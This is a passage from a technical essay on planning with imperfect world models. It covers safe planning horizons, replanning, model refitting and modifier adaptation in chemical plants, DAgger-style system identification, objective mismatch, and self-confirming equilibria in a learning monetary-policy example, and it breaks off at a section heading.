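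A planner will probably find reversals more often than by chance, because selection favours overvalued plans. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that if the score depends only on the predicted end point, nothing keeps the search close to the actions in the training data.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, measured how well a model's ranking of plans matches the real ranking. Their models turn a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how actions will change it. The planner scores each plan by how close its predicted final state is to that of a goal image. For each of 30 start-goal pairs, they ran 64 random plans in both the model and a simulator, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

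The baseline model's correlation was 0.28 on pushing an object, 0.50 on reaching and 0.55 on navigating between two rooms. With regular replanning, the planner succeeded in 49%, 82% and 98% of attempts, respectively. If the costs were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.55 would mean that the model ranked roughly three in ten pairs of plans backwards, yet the planner reached almost every navigation goal.

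The average correlation does not fully explain success, though. On the pushing task, training the model to identify the action that led from one state to the next raised the correlation to 0.42 and success to 64%. When the model was also trained to predict the action that a demonstrator took towards the goal, success rose to 93%, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.41. Random plans are a poor guide to the end of a search, when the remaining candidates may all be good and differ only slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that the model orders two plans correctly if their real costs differ by enough to outweigh its errors. As this difference shrinks, smaller errors can reverse the order, although choosing the worse of two nearly equal plans also does less harm.

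### The safe horizon

To separate small reversals from serious ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if the real world favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If an action always works but the model gives it a 1% chance of failure, its error is 0.01. No set of policies contains a reversal larger than ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

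*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The formula rests on a result from Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, then after *t* steps at least (1 − δ)*ᵗ* of it is still in the right place. For δ = 0.01 that is 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. It follows that, for an effective horizon *h*, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most

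*B* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

A reversal of more than ε on both sides requires the errors for the two policies to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. This cannot happen if *B* is no larger than ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for *h* gives the safe horizon.

Older versions of the bound add a new error of δ at every step, so the total probability they count as misplaced can eventually exceed 1. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 101 steps, the older bound is 101, which is the most any policy could earn, so it gives the planner no information. Lobel and Parr's bound is 50.5.

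For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. For δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. A model that is a hundred times better therefore extends the horizon only about ninefold.

However, this comparison keeps the tolerance at 1 while the maximum total reward grows. A reversal of 1 is about 9% of the most an agent can earn over 11 steps, but only 1% over 101. If the tolerance is always one eleventh of the maximum total, the same bound gives a horizon that grows almost in proportion to the model's accuracy.

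| Largest model error, δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1/11 of the maximum |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,001 |

A small example proves that no better formula based on δ alone is possible. An agent earns 1 per step until it slips, and nothing from then on. One action never slips, and the other slips 1% of the time, but the model swaps these probabilities. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the slippery one 10, so a planner that follows the model loses exactly 1. At a horizon of 101, the actions are worth 101 and 50.5, so the planner loses half its reward.

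Most models do better than this worst case. In some small examples from the paper, with γ = 0.9, the largest reversal for a model error of 0.81 was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. For an error of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. The more accurate model had the larger reversal because the effect of an error depends on where it occurs.

The tolerance also does not directly limit how much the planner can lose. Suppose the model gives both actions a 1% chance of slipping, but the real chances are 0% and 2%. The model ranks the actions equally, so it does not reverse their order. Yet at a horizon of 11, a planner that happens to pick the worse action loses 1.83. In general, the loss inside the safe horizon can approach 2ε.

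### Replanning and the horizon

The safe horizon limits how far ahead the planner counts rewards, not how many actions it carries out before replanning. An agent that replans at every step can still exceed it. In the slipping example, as at the painted door, the agent makes each new plan with the same model, so it repeats the same mistake.

The policies in the theorem already react to the current state. When the agent can observe the whole state, solving the model once for every state gives the same actions as solving it again at each step, if both use the same discount factor. The comparison therefore already includes the protection that feedback gives against disturbances, and the reversals still occur.

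In MPC, a planner can search only a few steps ahead and still have a long horizon, because many planners add an estimate of all later reward at the end of the search. If that estimate comes from the same model with γ = 0.99, a five-step search still has an effective horizon of 100 steps. Replanning reduces exposure to the model's errors only if the planner also gives less weight to distant predictions or takes them from something more reliable than the model.

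Updating the model does not necessarily lengthen the safe horizon either, because δ is a maximum over all states and actions. If the model's prediction for one untried action is completely wrong, δ equals 1, which for ε = 1 shortens the horizon to two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Refitting the model to states the agent has already visited may not correct this error. The search may then favour that action because, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes, planning can lead the model into states absent from its training data, where its errors compound.

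A single worst-case figure can also be too cautious, because an agent that never goes near the faulty prediction does not need to limit its planning to two steps. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses a separate horizon for each state, using a learned estimate of the accumulated model error around it. This made policy learning significantly more efficient in its experiments. But this estimate, like the model, comes from data, so it is least reliable in states the agent has not visited.

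### Planning less far ahead than the task requires

The safe-horizon theorem uses the same discount factor for planning and for evaluating the result. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses separate ones. The task determines the evaluation horizon, but the designer can shorten the planning horizon. The paper shows that when the model comes from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon can earn more reward, even as measured over the longer evaluation horizon.

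They explain this as overfitting. With γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ increases, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, that number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies, so errors in the model can affect the choice of policy in many more ways.

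If the planner uses an effective horizon *h* and the task has a longer one, *h*(eval), the loss is with high probability at most

(*h*(eval) − *h*) + 2*h*² · √(*L*/(2*n*)),

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of samples of each action in each state, and *L* is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with the number of possible policies. The first part is the price of ignoring later rewards, and the second is the price of trusting the model. If *L* stays roughly constant, the best horizon grows with the square root of *n*, so doubling it takes four times the data.

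Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random environments with ten states and an evaluation horizon of 100 steps. They estimated each model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps. However, each action in these environments leads to a random selection of states, so its effects probably fade quickly. Such a short horizon would do far more harm in a maze.

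Arumugam and colleagues replicated the experiment and calculated the bound for similar environments. Following the bound would mean counting only the immediate reward with fewer than about 50,000 samples for each action in each state, and using the full horizon with more than about 900,000. The bound therefore predicts that more data justifies a longer horizon, but it is much too pessimistic to use for setting the horizon. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation. They planned with part of the data, tested the resulting policies in a model built from the rest, and came close to the best fixed horizon for each amount of data.

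Limited search can have the same effect as limited data. On a larger problem, Jiang and colleagues gave the planner an exact simulator but let it sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each action. In each case, the planner earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. *POMRL* (2022) likewise finds that the best horizon lengthens as experience from related tasks improves the model.

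*Certified World Models* (2026) calculates how many steps ahead a learned model of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the controller has to swing up, can predict within a set error. For one version of the model, the limit was 82 steps, but the planner earned the most reward when it planned 41 steps ahead. For another version, the limit was 156 steps and the best depth was 78. Plans of 164 steps or more never succeeded. Keeping plans within the calculated limit was therefore not enough to get the best results, and tuning the depth by trial worked at least as well as using the calculation.

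### What a short horizon misses

A short horizon makes the planner neglect delayed consequences, even those that the model predicts correctly. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 now and a penalty of 5 in twenty steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the planner values the penalty at 4.1 and avoids the action. With γ = 0.9, it values the penalty at only 0.6 and takes the action. The planner will give the penalty more weight when it replans closer to it, but by then the agent may be unable to prevent it.

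The loss from planning over a short horizon depends on the environment. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study this loss for accurate models and relate it to features of the rewards and transitions.

Planning only a few steps ahead can greatly reduce a robot's success, even with a perfect model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead and chose the actions predicted to bring the robot closest to a target. When the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, replaced the planner's learned model, success was 92% with the target five steps away and 41% with it twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so its errors lowered success there by only one percentage point, far less than the short horizon did. A robot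 may have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position, and a planner that scores five-step plans by distance gives such a move a poor score.

On complete tasks, which took an expert 16 to 53 steps, a five-step planner that never observed the real outcome succeeded in 23% of attempts. Replanning from new observations raised this to 30%, and looking as far ahead as the goal raised it to 47%, even though errors had more steps to build up. Anyone choosing the horizon from the bound on model error alone would have avoided the longer one. Giving the five-step planner a series of nearby subgoals worked best, with 76% of attempts succeeding.

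*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar drop in a two-room navigation task, where the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The paper attributes the failures to the planner's objective rather than the model's predictions.

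Replanning can cause trouble even with a perfect model if the score does not match what the agent will carry out. Suppose the planner looks ten steps ahead, scores only the predicted state at step ten, and carries out two actions before it plans again. If the goal is three steps away, a plan that waits for seven steps and then goes there scores as well as one that leaves at once. The agent may wait for two steps, face the same choice again, and never leave.

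In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a 2026 conference paper, Vesessook and Yang examine the mismatch between the step a planner scores and the steps its controller carries out in learned world models. Scoring the last step the controller will carry out restored performance on object pushing and two-room navigation. Also scoring every step along the way substantially restored performance on a broader set of standard tasks. They conclude that a test which scores a step the controller never reaches directly can make a fault in the planner look like a fault in the model, and they ask researchers to report both the replanning interval and the step they score.

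Better timing of the score was not enough when the agent had to take a misleading route through a far door. The best planner that used a single score for each state succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, even with an estimate of later reward, while a planner that steered towards intermediate waypoints succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Waypoints let the agent use its model only over short distances, but the route then has to come from another source. In the robot experiments it came from an expert's demonstration. A planner that chose its own waypoints would again depend on long-range predictions.

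## Does refitting the model to new data lead to the right decision?

Replanning leaves the model's errors in place, whatever horizon the planner uses. The next remedy is to correct the model itself. Chemical engineers have done this for decades in real-time optimisation, the search for a plant's most profitable operating conditions. The traditional method, the two-step approach, adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the latest measurements, then computes the best conditions under the refitted model. The operators apply these conditions, wait for the plant to settle, and start again. The cycle takes hours to days, according to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020).

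The two-step approach works well against parametric error. *Model Adequacy for Real-Time Optimization*, a 2012 conference abstract, says the plant can reach its optimum in a single round if the model has the right structure and the data can identify its parameters. Under structural error, it says, where the scheme ends up is "anyone's guess". In *Real-Time Optimization when Plant and Model have Different Sets of Inputs*, Costello, François and Bonvin (2013) consider it very unlikely to end up at the true optimum. They say complex processes almost always involve structural error, because engineers simplify when they build a model.

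### A loop that settles in the wrong place

Suppose a plant's output is *y* = 3 + 2*u*, where the operators choose the input *u*, and its profit is *y* − *u*²/2. The model is *y* = *q*·*u*, where *q* is the only parameter. The model has a structural error, because no value of *q* can reproduce the constant 3. Its predicted profit is highest at *u* = *q*. The plant's real profit is highest at *u* = 2, where it is 5.

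The operators start at *u* = 1 and measure an output of 5, so the fit gives *q* = 5. The optimiser then chooses *u* = 5 and predicts a profit of 12.5. The real output is 13 instead of the predicted 25, and the profit is only 0.5. If nobody refits the model, the plant stays at *u* = 5.

Refitting at *u* = 5 gives *q* = 13/5 = 2.6, which is also the next input. Each later input is 2 + 3/*u*, where *u* is the previous input.

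| Round | Fitted *q* and chosen *u* | Predicted profit | Real profit |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.38 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 4.97 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 4.35 | 4.55 |
| Limit | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Here, refitting reduces the gap to the best possible profit from 4.5 to 0.5 and eliminates the disappointment, which was 12 in the first round. But the remaining gap is permanent. Once the loop has settled, every prediction comes true, so an engineer who judged the model by its prediction error would find nothing wrong with it.

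The plant also earned 4.5 at *u* = 1, before any optimisation. If it had started at *u* = 1.5, where it earns 4.88, the loop would have permanently lowered its profit. Even if the plant started at the optimum, *u* = 2, the loop would move it away. The fit there gives *q* = 3.5, the next input is 3.5, and the loop again settles at 3.

Keeping the old data does not solve the problem. A least-squares fit to all measurements so far also ends up at 3, though more slowly, because measurements near the settled point eventually outweigh the early ones.

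The plant's loss depends on the size of the structural error. If the constant in the plant's equation were 0.1 instead of 3, the loop would settle at 2.05 and the plant would lose about 0.001. If the constant were 8, the loop would settle at 4 and the plant would earn 8 instead of 10. Small structural errors therefore cause small losses in this example, as small parametric errors do in linear-quadratic control.

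### Outputs and slopes

The loop chooses the wrong input because refitting matches the model's output to the plant's, while the best input depends on the slope, meaning how much the output changes with the input. At *u* = 3, the model and the plant both give an output of 9, but the model's output rises by 3 per extra unit of input and the plant's by only 2. The marginal cost of the input there is 3, so the model predicts that no small change would help, although the plant would earn more with less input.

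With one parameter, the model can match the level or the slope, but not both. Setting *q* to 2 gives the right slope and the right decision, *u* = 2, but the model then predicts an output of 4 when the plant produces 7. *Model Adequacy for Real-Time Optimization* argues more generally that, under structural error, a refitted model usually has too few free parameters to reach the plant's optimum.

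Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, describe how this happens over several rounds. The fitted parameters change from one operating point to the next to make up for the missing structure, so each fit is accurate only near the point where the data came from. The predicted slopes can be wrong, sometimes even in sign. In the third round of the example, at *u* = 2.6, the refitted model predicts that profit rises by about 0.55 per unit of input, when it falls by 0.6. The optimiser raises the input to 3.15, and profit drops from 4.82 to 4.33.

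In 1994 Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor worked out what a model needs for the two-step approach to succeed, a property called model adequacy. As del Rio Chanona and colleagues put it, the model's optimum must match the plant's for at least one setting of the parameters. The example meets this condition at *q* = 2, but refitting must also produce that value, and at the plant's optimum it gives *q* = 3.5 instead.

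In *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) define a model as adequate if the scheme that uses it can settle at the plant's optimum. By this definition, the example's model is inadequate. They add that the conditions for the two-step approach are hard to meet and to verify. One difficulty is that checking them directly requires knowing the optimum that the engineers are trying to find.

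The standard test case is the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated chemical reactor from 1960. In the simulated plant, A and B form an intermediate, C, which reacts with more B to make the products P and E. C also reacts with P to make G, which uses up some of the P. The model leaves out C and replaces the three reactions with two, whose rates the engineers can adjust. Marchetti and colleagues report that this model fits the simulated concentrations very well, but the two-step approach still fails to reach the optimum.

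### Correcting the slope directly

In 1979 Roberts proposed a scheme that still refitted the model but also corrected the slope of its objective, using slopes measured on the plant. Later researchers found that they could drop the refitting without changing the operating point the scheme converged to. The resulting method, modifier adaptation, keeps the model's parameters fixed and corrects the optimisation problem.

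Let Φ(*u*) be the profit that the model predicts and Φ*ₚ*(*u*) the plant's real profit. After running the plant at *uₖ*, the scheme calculates two corrections, called modifiers:

ε*ₖ* = Φ*ₚ*(*uₖ*) − Φ(*uₖ*)

λ*ₖ* = Φ*ₚ*′(*uₖ*) − Φ′(*uₖ*),

where the prime denotes the slope. It then finds the input that maximises

Φ(*u*) + ε*ₖ* + λ*ₖ*·(*u* − *uₖ*).

At *uₖ*, this corrected curve has the plant's real profit and slope. The ε term raises or lowers the whole curve, so it does not affect which input is best. The scheme corrects constraints in the same way, but there ε matters because it moves the predicted limit to match the measured one. With several inputs, λ has one component for each.

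In the example, suppose the model keeps *q* = 5 from the first fit. Its profit has a slope of 5 − *u*, against 2 − *u* for the plant, so λ is −3 everywhere. At *u* = 1 the predicted profit is correct, so ε is 0. The corrected profit is

5*u* − *u*²/2 − 3(*u* − 1) = 3 + 2*u* − *u*²/2,

which is exactly the plant's profit. The optimiser chooses *u* = 2 in the next round and stays there. It takes only one round because the model's error is a straight line, so a straight-line correction removes it completely. In most plants the correction is exact only at the current operating point, and the scheme has to repeat it.

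The main theorem is that if modifier adaptation settles at a point that meets the optimality conditions of the corrected problem, that point also meets the plant's optimality conditions. Without constraints, this means that the slope of the real profit is zero. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (Bunin, 2014) gives a short proof. The correction makes the model's slope equal the plant's at the current point. If the optimiser stays at that point, the corrected slope there is zero, so the plant's slope is zero too. The proof does not require the model to have the right structure. With constraints, meeting the optimality conditions means that no small permitted change would improve the profit to first order.

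A lower peak or even a minimum also has zero slope, so a zero slope does not prove that the plant has reached its best point. Modifier adaptation's adequacy condition is still much easier to meet than that of the two-step approach. Without constraints, it is enough for the model's profit curve to bend downwards at the plant's optimum. Engineers can guarantee this without knowing where the optimum is by using a model whose curve bends downwards everywhere.

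Modifier adaptation reaches the right decision with a fixed world model that keeps its structural error, while the two-step approach updates its model every round and still gets the decision wrong. The view that a fixed model is to blame therefore needs qualifying. Modifier adaptation is still a form of learning, since it adjusts the modifiers using data from the plant. It succeeds because it measures the quantity that determines the best input.

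### Filters and convergence

The theorem assumes that the scheme settles, but it may not. Suppose the profit curves of the plant and the model are both parabolas, and the plant's is *r* times as sharply curved as the model's. Each round then multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − *r*, so the scheme settles only if *r* is between 0 and 2, the same range as for the strength of the action in the scalar plant.

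Engineers therefore usually filter the corrections. One filter carries out only a fraction *K* of the change that the optimiser recommends. Each round then multiplies the distance by 1 − *K*·*r*, so with *K* = 0.5 and *r* = 3 it goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25. Another filter averages the modifiers over time:

λ*ₖ* = (1 − *K*)·λ*ₖ*₋₁ + *K*·(newly measured difference in slope).

Filtering also reduces the effect of noise, but it slows the scheme down. With *K* = 0.5 and λ starting at zero, the inputs in the original example go through 3.5, 2.75 and 2.38 on their way to 2. Mandur and Budman point out that there is no systematic way to choose *K* in advance.

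Bunin gives two reasons why the basic scheme is not guaranteed to converge. First, the scheme corrects the model at one point but then searches the entire range of inputs, including regions where the correction is of little use. Second, it moves to each new point whether or not the plant performs better there, so one bad step can undo all earlier progress.

Bunin's remedy comes from trust-region methods in numerical optimisation. The optimiser may search only within a certain radius of the best point so far. After each trial, the scheme divides the real improvement by the predicted one. If the ratio is high enough, the new point becomes the centre of the next search; otherwise, the scheme keeps the old centre and shrinks the radius. He proves that, for an unconstrained plant, the slope at the centre then approaches zero if the profit curve is smooth, with bounded height and curvature, and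 the measured values and slopes are exact.

The trust region, like a short planning horizon, limits how far an optimiser can follow its model before checking it. But the scheme can reject a bad point only after trying it on the real plant. Marchetti and colleagues consider this a severe limitation when the slopes are already known, though the rejected trials can help to estimate the slopes when they are not.

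### What measuring the slope costs

Operators have to estimate the slope of the profit because no instrument measures it directly. The simplest method is to change each input slightly, one at a time, and wait for the plant to settle after each change. With two inputs, Costello and colleagues needed three operating points per round, and a plant with twenty inputs would need twenty-one.

The studies that Marchetti and colleagues reviewed typically had fewer than five inputs, which they think reflects this difficulty. Only five used real equipment, four in laboratories and one in industry. Correcting the slope only in the directions that matter most reduces the work. For a small power-generating kite, this cut the number of directions to measure from 40 to 2. But the scheme then guarantees only that no small change in those directions would improve the result.

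Noise makes the slope harder to measure. For one input and two measurements a distance *h* apart, Marchetti and colleagues' bound on the error in the slope is

*d*·*h*/2 + δ/*h*,

where *d* is the greatest curvature of the profit and δ is the width of the band that contains the measurement noise. The first term grows with *h*, because the slope changes between the two points. The second term shrinks with *h*, because noise matters less when the real difference is larger.

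In the example, *d* is 1. If δ is 0.02, the best spacing is 0.2, which limits the error in the slope to 0.2. An error of that size would move the final input to 1.8 or 2.2 and reduce profit by 0.02. With a spacing of 0.02, the bound rises to 1.01, and an error that large would put the input as far from the optimum as the two-step approach does. Using better instruments to cut the noise to a quarter only halves the smallest possible bound.

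The plant may also break constraints along the way. The theorem guarantees that the final point satisfies them, but a correction that is exact at one operating point can put the next one beyond a pressure or temperature limit. Small test changes can also break a limit when the plant already runs close to it. Engineers can leave a margin or add controllers that hold the plant at its limits. Some methods keep every trial within the constraints, but they often converge slowly.

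Modifier adaptation does not fit the model's outputs, so the model's predictions of them can stay wrong. In the example, the model with *q* = 5 still predicts an output of 10 at *u* = 2, where the plant produces 7. Such errors matter if, for instance, the operators also need the model to predict toxic by-products. Mandur and Budman propose refitting the parameters to the measured slopes, then adding a correction to the outputs to restore their fit. In the example, this changes *q* from 5 to 2 and adds 3 to the output, which gives exactly the plant's equation. Their method, which they tested on a simulated bioprocess, still requires measured slopes.

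del Rio Chanona and colleagues avoid measuring slopes directly. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve and estimates its uncertainty, to learn the difference between the plant and the model from past data. A trust region limits each step, and the uncertainty estimates help to choose informative trials. They tested this in simulation, including on a photobioreactor with a dozen decision variables. Their planner again relies on a learned model, this time of the error, so the trust region has to keep it close to the data.

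### Learning from the planner's own trials

Both methods for chemical plants search for a single set of operating conditions, but a robot or helicopter needs a policy for many states, and its model may be wrong in different ways in each. Ross and Bagnell (2012) prove a strong positive result for this case in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The result covers structural error, because "agnostic" means that the real system need not match any model the learner can represent.

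Their algorithm adapts Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, an earlier method for learning from an expert. It starts with an initial model and repeats four steps:

1. compute a good policy for the current model;
2. run that policy on the real system and record what happens;
3. collect an equal amount of data from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations;
4. update the model on the accumulated data and return to the first step.

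The update must use a no-regret learning method, which is one whose average prediction loss over all rounds approaches that of the best single model in the class, chosen with hindsight.

Let π′ be any policy to compare against. Ross and Bagnell prove that the total cost of the learned policy exceeds that of π′ by at most

ε(plan) + *c*·*H*·(ε(class) + ε(regret)).

Here ε(plan) measures how far the planner falls short of π′ within its own models. The term ε(class) is the average prediction error of the best model in the class on all the data collected, and ε(regret) shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The coverage factor *c* is the largest ratio of how often π′ visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the exploration data. *H* equals γ*C*/(1 − γ)², where *C* is the range of possible costs per step.

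With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1, *H* is 90. If planning is perfect, the regret has vanished, *c* is 2 and ε(class) is 0.01, the learned policy's total cost is at most 1.8 higher than that of π′, where the maximum possible total is 10. With γ = 0.99, the same assumptions give a bound of 198, although the total cost can't exceed 100. So the guarantee also becomes useless at long horizons unless the model is very accurate.

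If the model is fitted only once, to the exploration data, the bound has an extra factor that depends on how often the learned policy visits states and actions that are rare in the data. Ross and Bagnell note that model exploitation draws the planner to these states and actions, and the factor can be arbitrarily large. Iterating removes it, because whatever the policy visits becomes training data for the next model. Unlike in the safe-horizon theorem, one bad prediction about an untried action does not spoil the bound, because ε(class) is an average over the data.

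This strongly supports the view that updating solves the problem, provided some model in the class predicts the collected data well and the exploration data covers what good policies do. If the expert never went through a mountain pass, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned policy will perform nearly as well as one that does.

When the first condition fails, the algorithm at least makes the failure visible. Ross and Bagnell emphasise that either it finds a good policy or no model in the class has a low error on the combined data. Suppose half the data in the refitting example come from an expert who always uses *u* = 2. A least-squares fit then settles at *q* = 3.12, and the planner earns 4.37, slightly less than with the two-step approach. But the model's prediction is now 0.76 too low at *u* = 2 and 0.49 too high at *u* = 3.12, and more data will not remove these errors. An engineer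 can see that the model needs another term. Adding a constant gives the exact equation, since the data now come from two different inputs. (At the settled point alone, the data could not separate the constant from the slope.)

Ross and Bagnell tested DAgger on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. In one hovering task, each command took effect one step late, a delay that the linear model could not represent from the current state. DAgger eventually produced good hovering with all three kinds of exploration data, whereas fitting the model once worked with only one of them. DAgger also outperformed the expert controller. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to a lack of exploration.

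However, the algorithm has to run every intermediate policy on the real system, including those that exploit the model's errors. The theorem limits how badly the final policy can perform, whether that is the best policy found or a random mixture of all of them, but it doesn't limit the damage done while learning. The agent at the cliff has only one attempt, so it can't crash and start again as a simulated helicopter can.

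### Objective mismatch

Neural networks have many more parameters than the models used in chemical plants, so they can represent both levels and slopes. But researchers usually train them only to predict well. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term objective mismatch for the difference between this training goal and the reward that the planner maximises. Training maximises the probability that the model assigns to the observed next states, and gives no extra weight to the predictions that decide which action looks best.

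One study compared the likelihood that models assigned to data with the reward a planner earned when it used them for model predictive control (MPC). It tested 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from an expert's successful runs, but there was no clear relationship on data from across the whole range of states.

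They also searched for a model that predicts well but leads to poor control. They took a trained model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 on the cart task, where the maximum is about 180, and changed only its last layer, roughly 1% of its parameters. The search lowered the reward to 98 while slightly improving the likelihood, so a developer who checked only the likelihood would have preferred the worse model. The planner replanned after every step, but this did not make up for the change. The result proves that such models exist close to good ones, but not that ordinary training often finds them.

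Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best trajectory, with the weight falling exponentially with distance. The planner then learned the cart task from less data. But when they trained only on points very close to that trajectory, performance fell because the model predicted poorly when the planner deviated slightly. This fits Ross and Bagnell's argument for training on the planner's own behaviour as well as an expert's. The weighting also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, so it is impractical for most tasks.

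Other researchers have since proposed several remedies, such as training the model directly for the reward its planner earns. In 2020 Lambert and colleagues noted that this would solve the problem in theory but had proved hard to scale to complex systems. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies and still describes how best to learn the model as unresolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single, unchanging task, because the model only needs to be accurate for what the current policy does. When the environment changes, the agent needs accurate predictions for its new behaviour, and a model fitted too closely to the old behaviour may not provide them.

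## What can a planner learn from data that its own plans produce?

A planner that updates its model gets data only on the actions it takes, and it takes the actions that score best under its current model. An error in the model about an untried action can therefore last forever. The chemical plant settled at the wrong input because its refitted model had a structural error, but this can also happen when the model's structure is right.

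Suppose a shop's daily sales are 10 − *p* at a price of *p*. Revenue is highest, at 25, when the price is 5. The owner knows that sales follow a straight line, *a* − *b*·*p*, but has to estimate *a* and *b*. She charges *a*/(2*b*), which would be the best price if her estimates were right. If she believes sales are 8 − (2/3)·*p*, she charges 6, expects to sell 4 and does sell 4. Revenue is 24, and every further day at that price confirms her belief. If she believes sales are 4 − *p*/4, she charges 8, sells the 2 she expected and earns 16. For any price between 0 and 10 other than 5, some wrong line makes that price look best and correctly predicts sales at that price.

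Charging a different price for one day would expose the mistake. At a price of 5, the first line predicts sales of 4.67, but the shop would sell 5. Control engineers call variation in the inputs "excitation" when there is enough of it to distinguish rival models. An owner who keeps charging the price she thinks is best produces no such variation.

### A government that fits its own Phillips curve

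Economists have studied this problem most closely in monetary policy. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found a Phillips curve in American data: unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. According to the QuantEcon lecture *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, they taught that policy could exploit this relation but warned that it might change. In *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), Thomas Sargent asked what happens when a government keeps re-estimating the curve and acting on its estimates.

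QuantEcon's *Priors, Escapes, and Learning Cycles* sets out the simplest version. The government picks a target for inflation, *x*, and actual inflation, π, equals *x* plus a random error. The public knows the target and expects inflation of *x*. Unemployment is

*U* = 5 − (π − *x*) + noise.

Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, so average unemployment is 5 whatever the target. The government wants to minimise the average of *U*² + π². Ignoring the noise, its best target is zero, which gives a loss of 25.

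The government does not know that expectations matter. It fits the line *U* = *a* + *b*·π by least squares and picks the target that would be best if the line were exactly true, which is

*x* = −*ab*/(1 + *b*²).

While the target stays constant, inflation varies only because of the random errors. These errors surprise the public, and each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by one point, so the fitted slope *b* is −1. The line passes through average inflation and average unemployment, so *a* is 5 plus the current target. The next target is *a*/2.

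Suppose the government starts at zero inflation and refits after each round to a large amount of data from that round.

| Round | Fitted *a* | New target | Predicted loss | Real loss |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.38 | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| Limit | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |

The predictions get better in every round, and the results get worse. The economy began at its best point, and refitting doubled the loss.

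The limit is a self-confirming equilibrium, where a wrong model correctly predicts everything the policy based on it brings about. Sargent and Williams, in *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation*, list its components: a true process that generates the data, an erroneous model that guides decisions, and the requirement that the two agree along the path those decisions produce. They can disagree badly off that path. The government's model, *U* = 10 − π, predicts unemployment of 10 at zero inflation, when it would actually be 5, but no data contradict this while inflation is at 5.

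The wrong model is only partly responsible for this outcome, however. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government with the correct model also ends up with inflation of 5 if it sets inflation after the public has formed its expectations and cannot commit to a rate beforehand. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* explains why the two outcomes are the same. The fitted line is the true curve for a public that expects inflation of 5, and the government's only mistake is to assume that these expectations would not change under another policy.

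A different regression on the same kind of data leads to a larger loss. If the government regresses inflation on unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment, it mistakes some of the noise in unemployment for an effect of inflation. When both kinds of noise are equally large, it estimates *U* = 25 − 2π and sets inflation at 10, which is also a self-confirming equilibrium, with a loss of 125.

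### Escapes towards zero inflation

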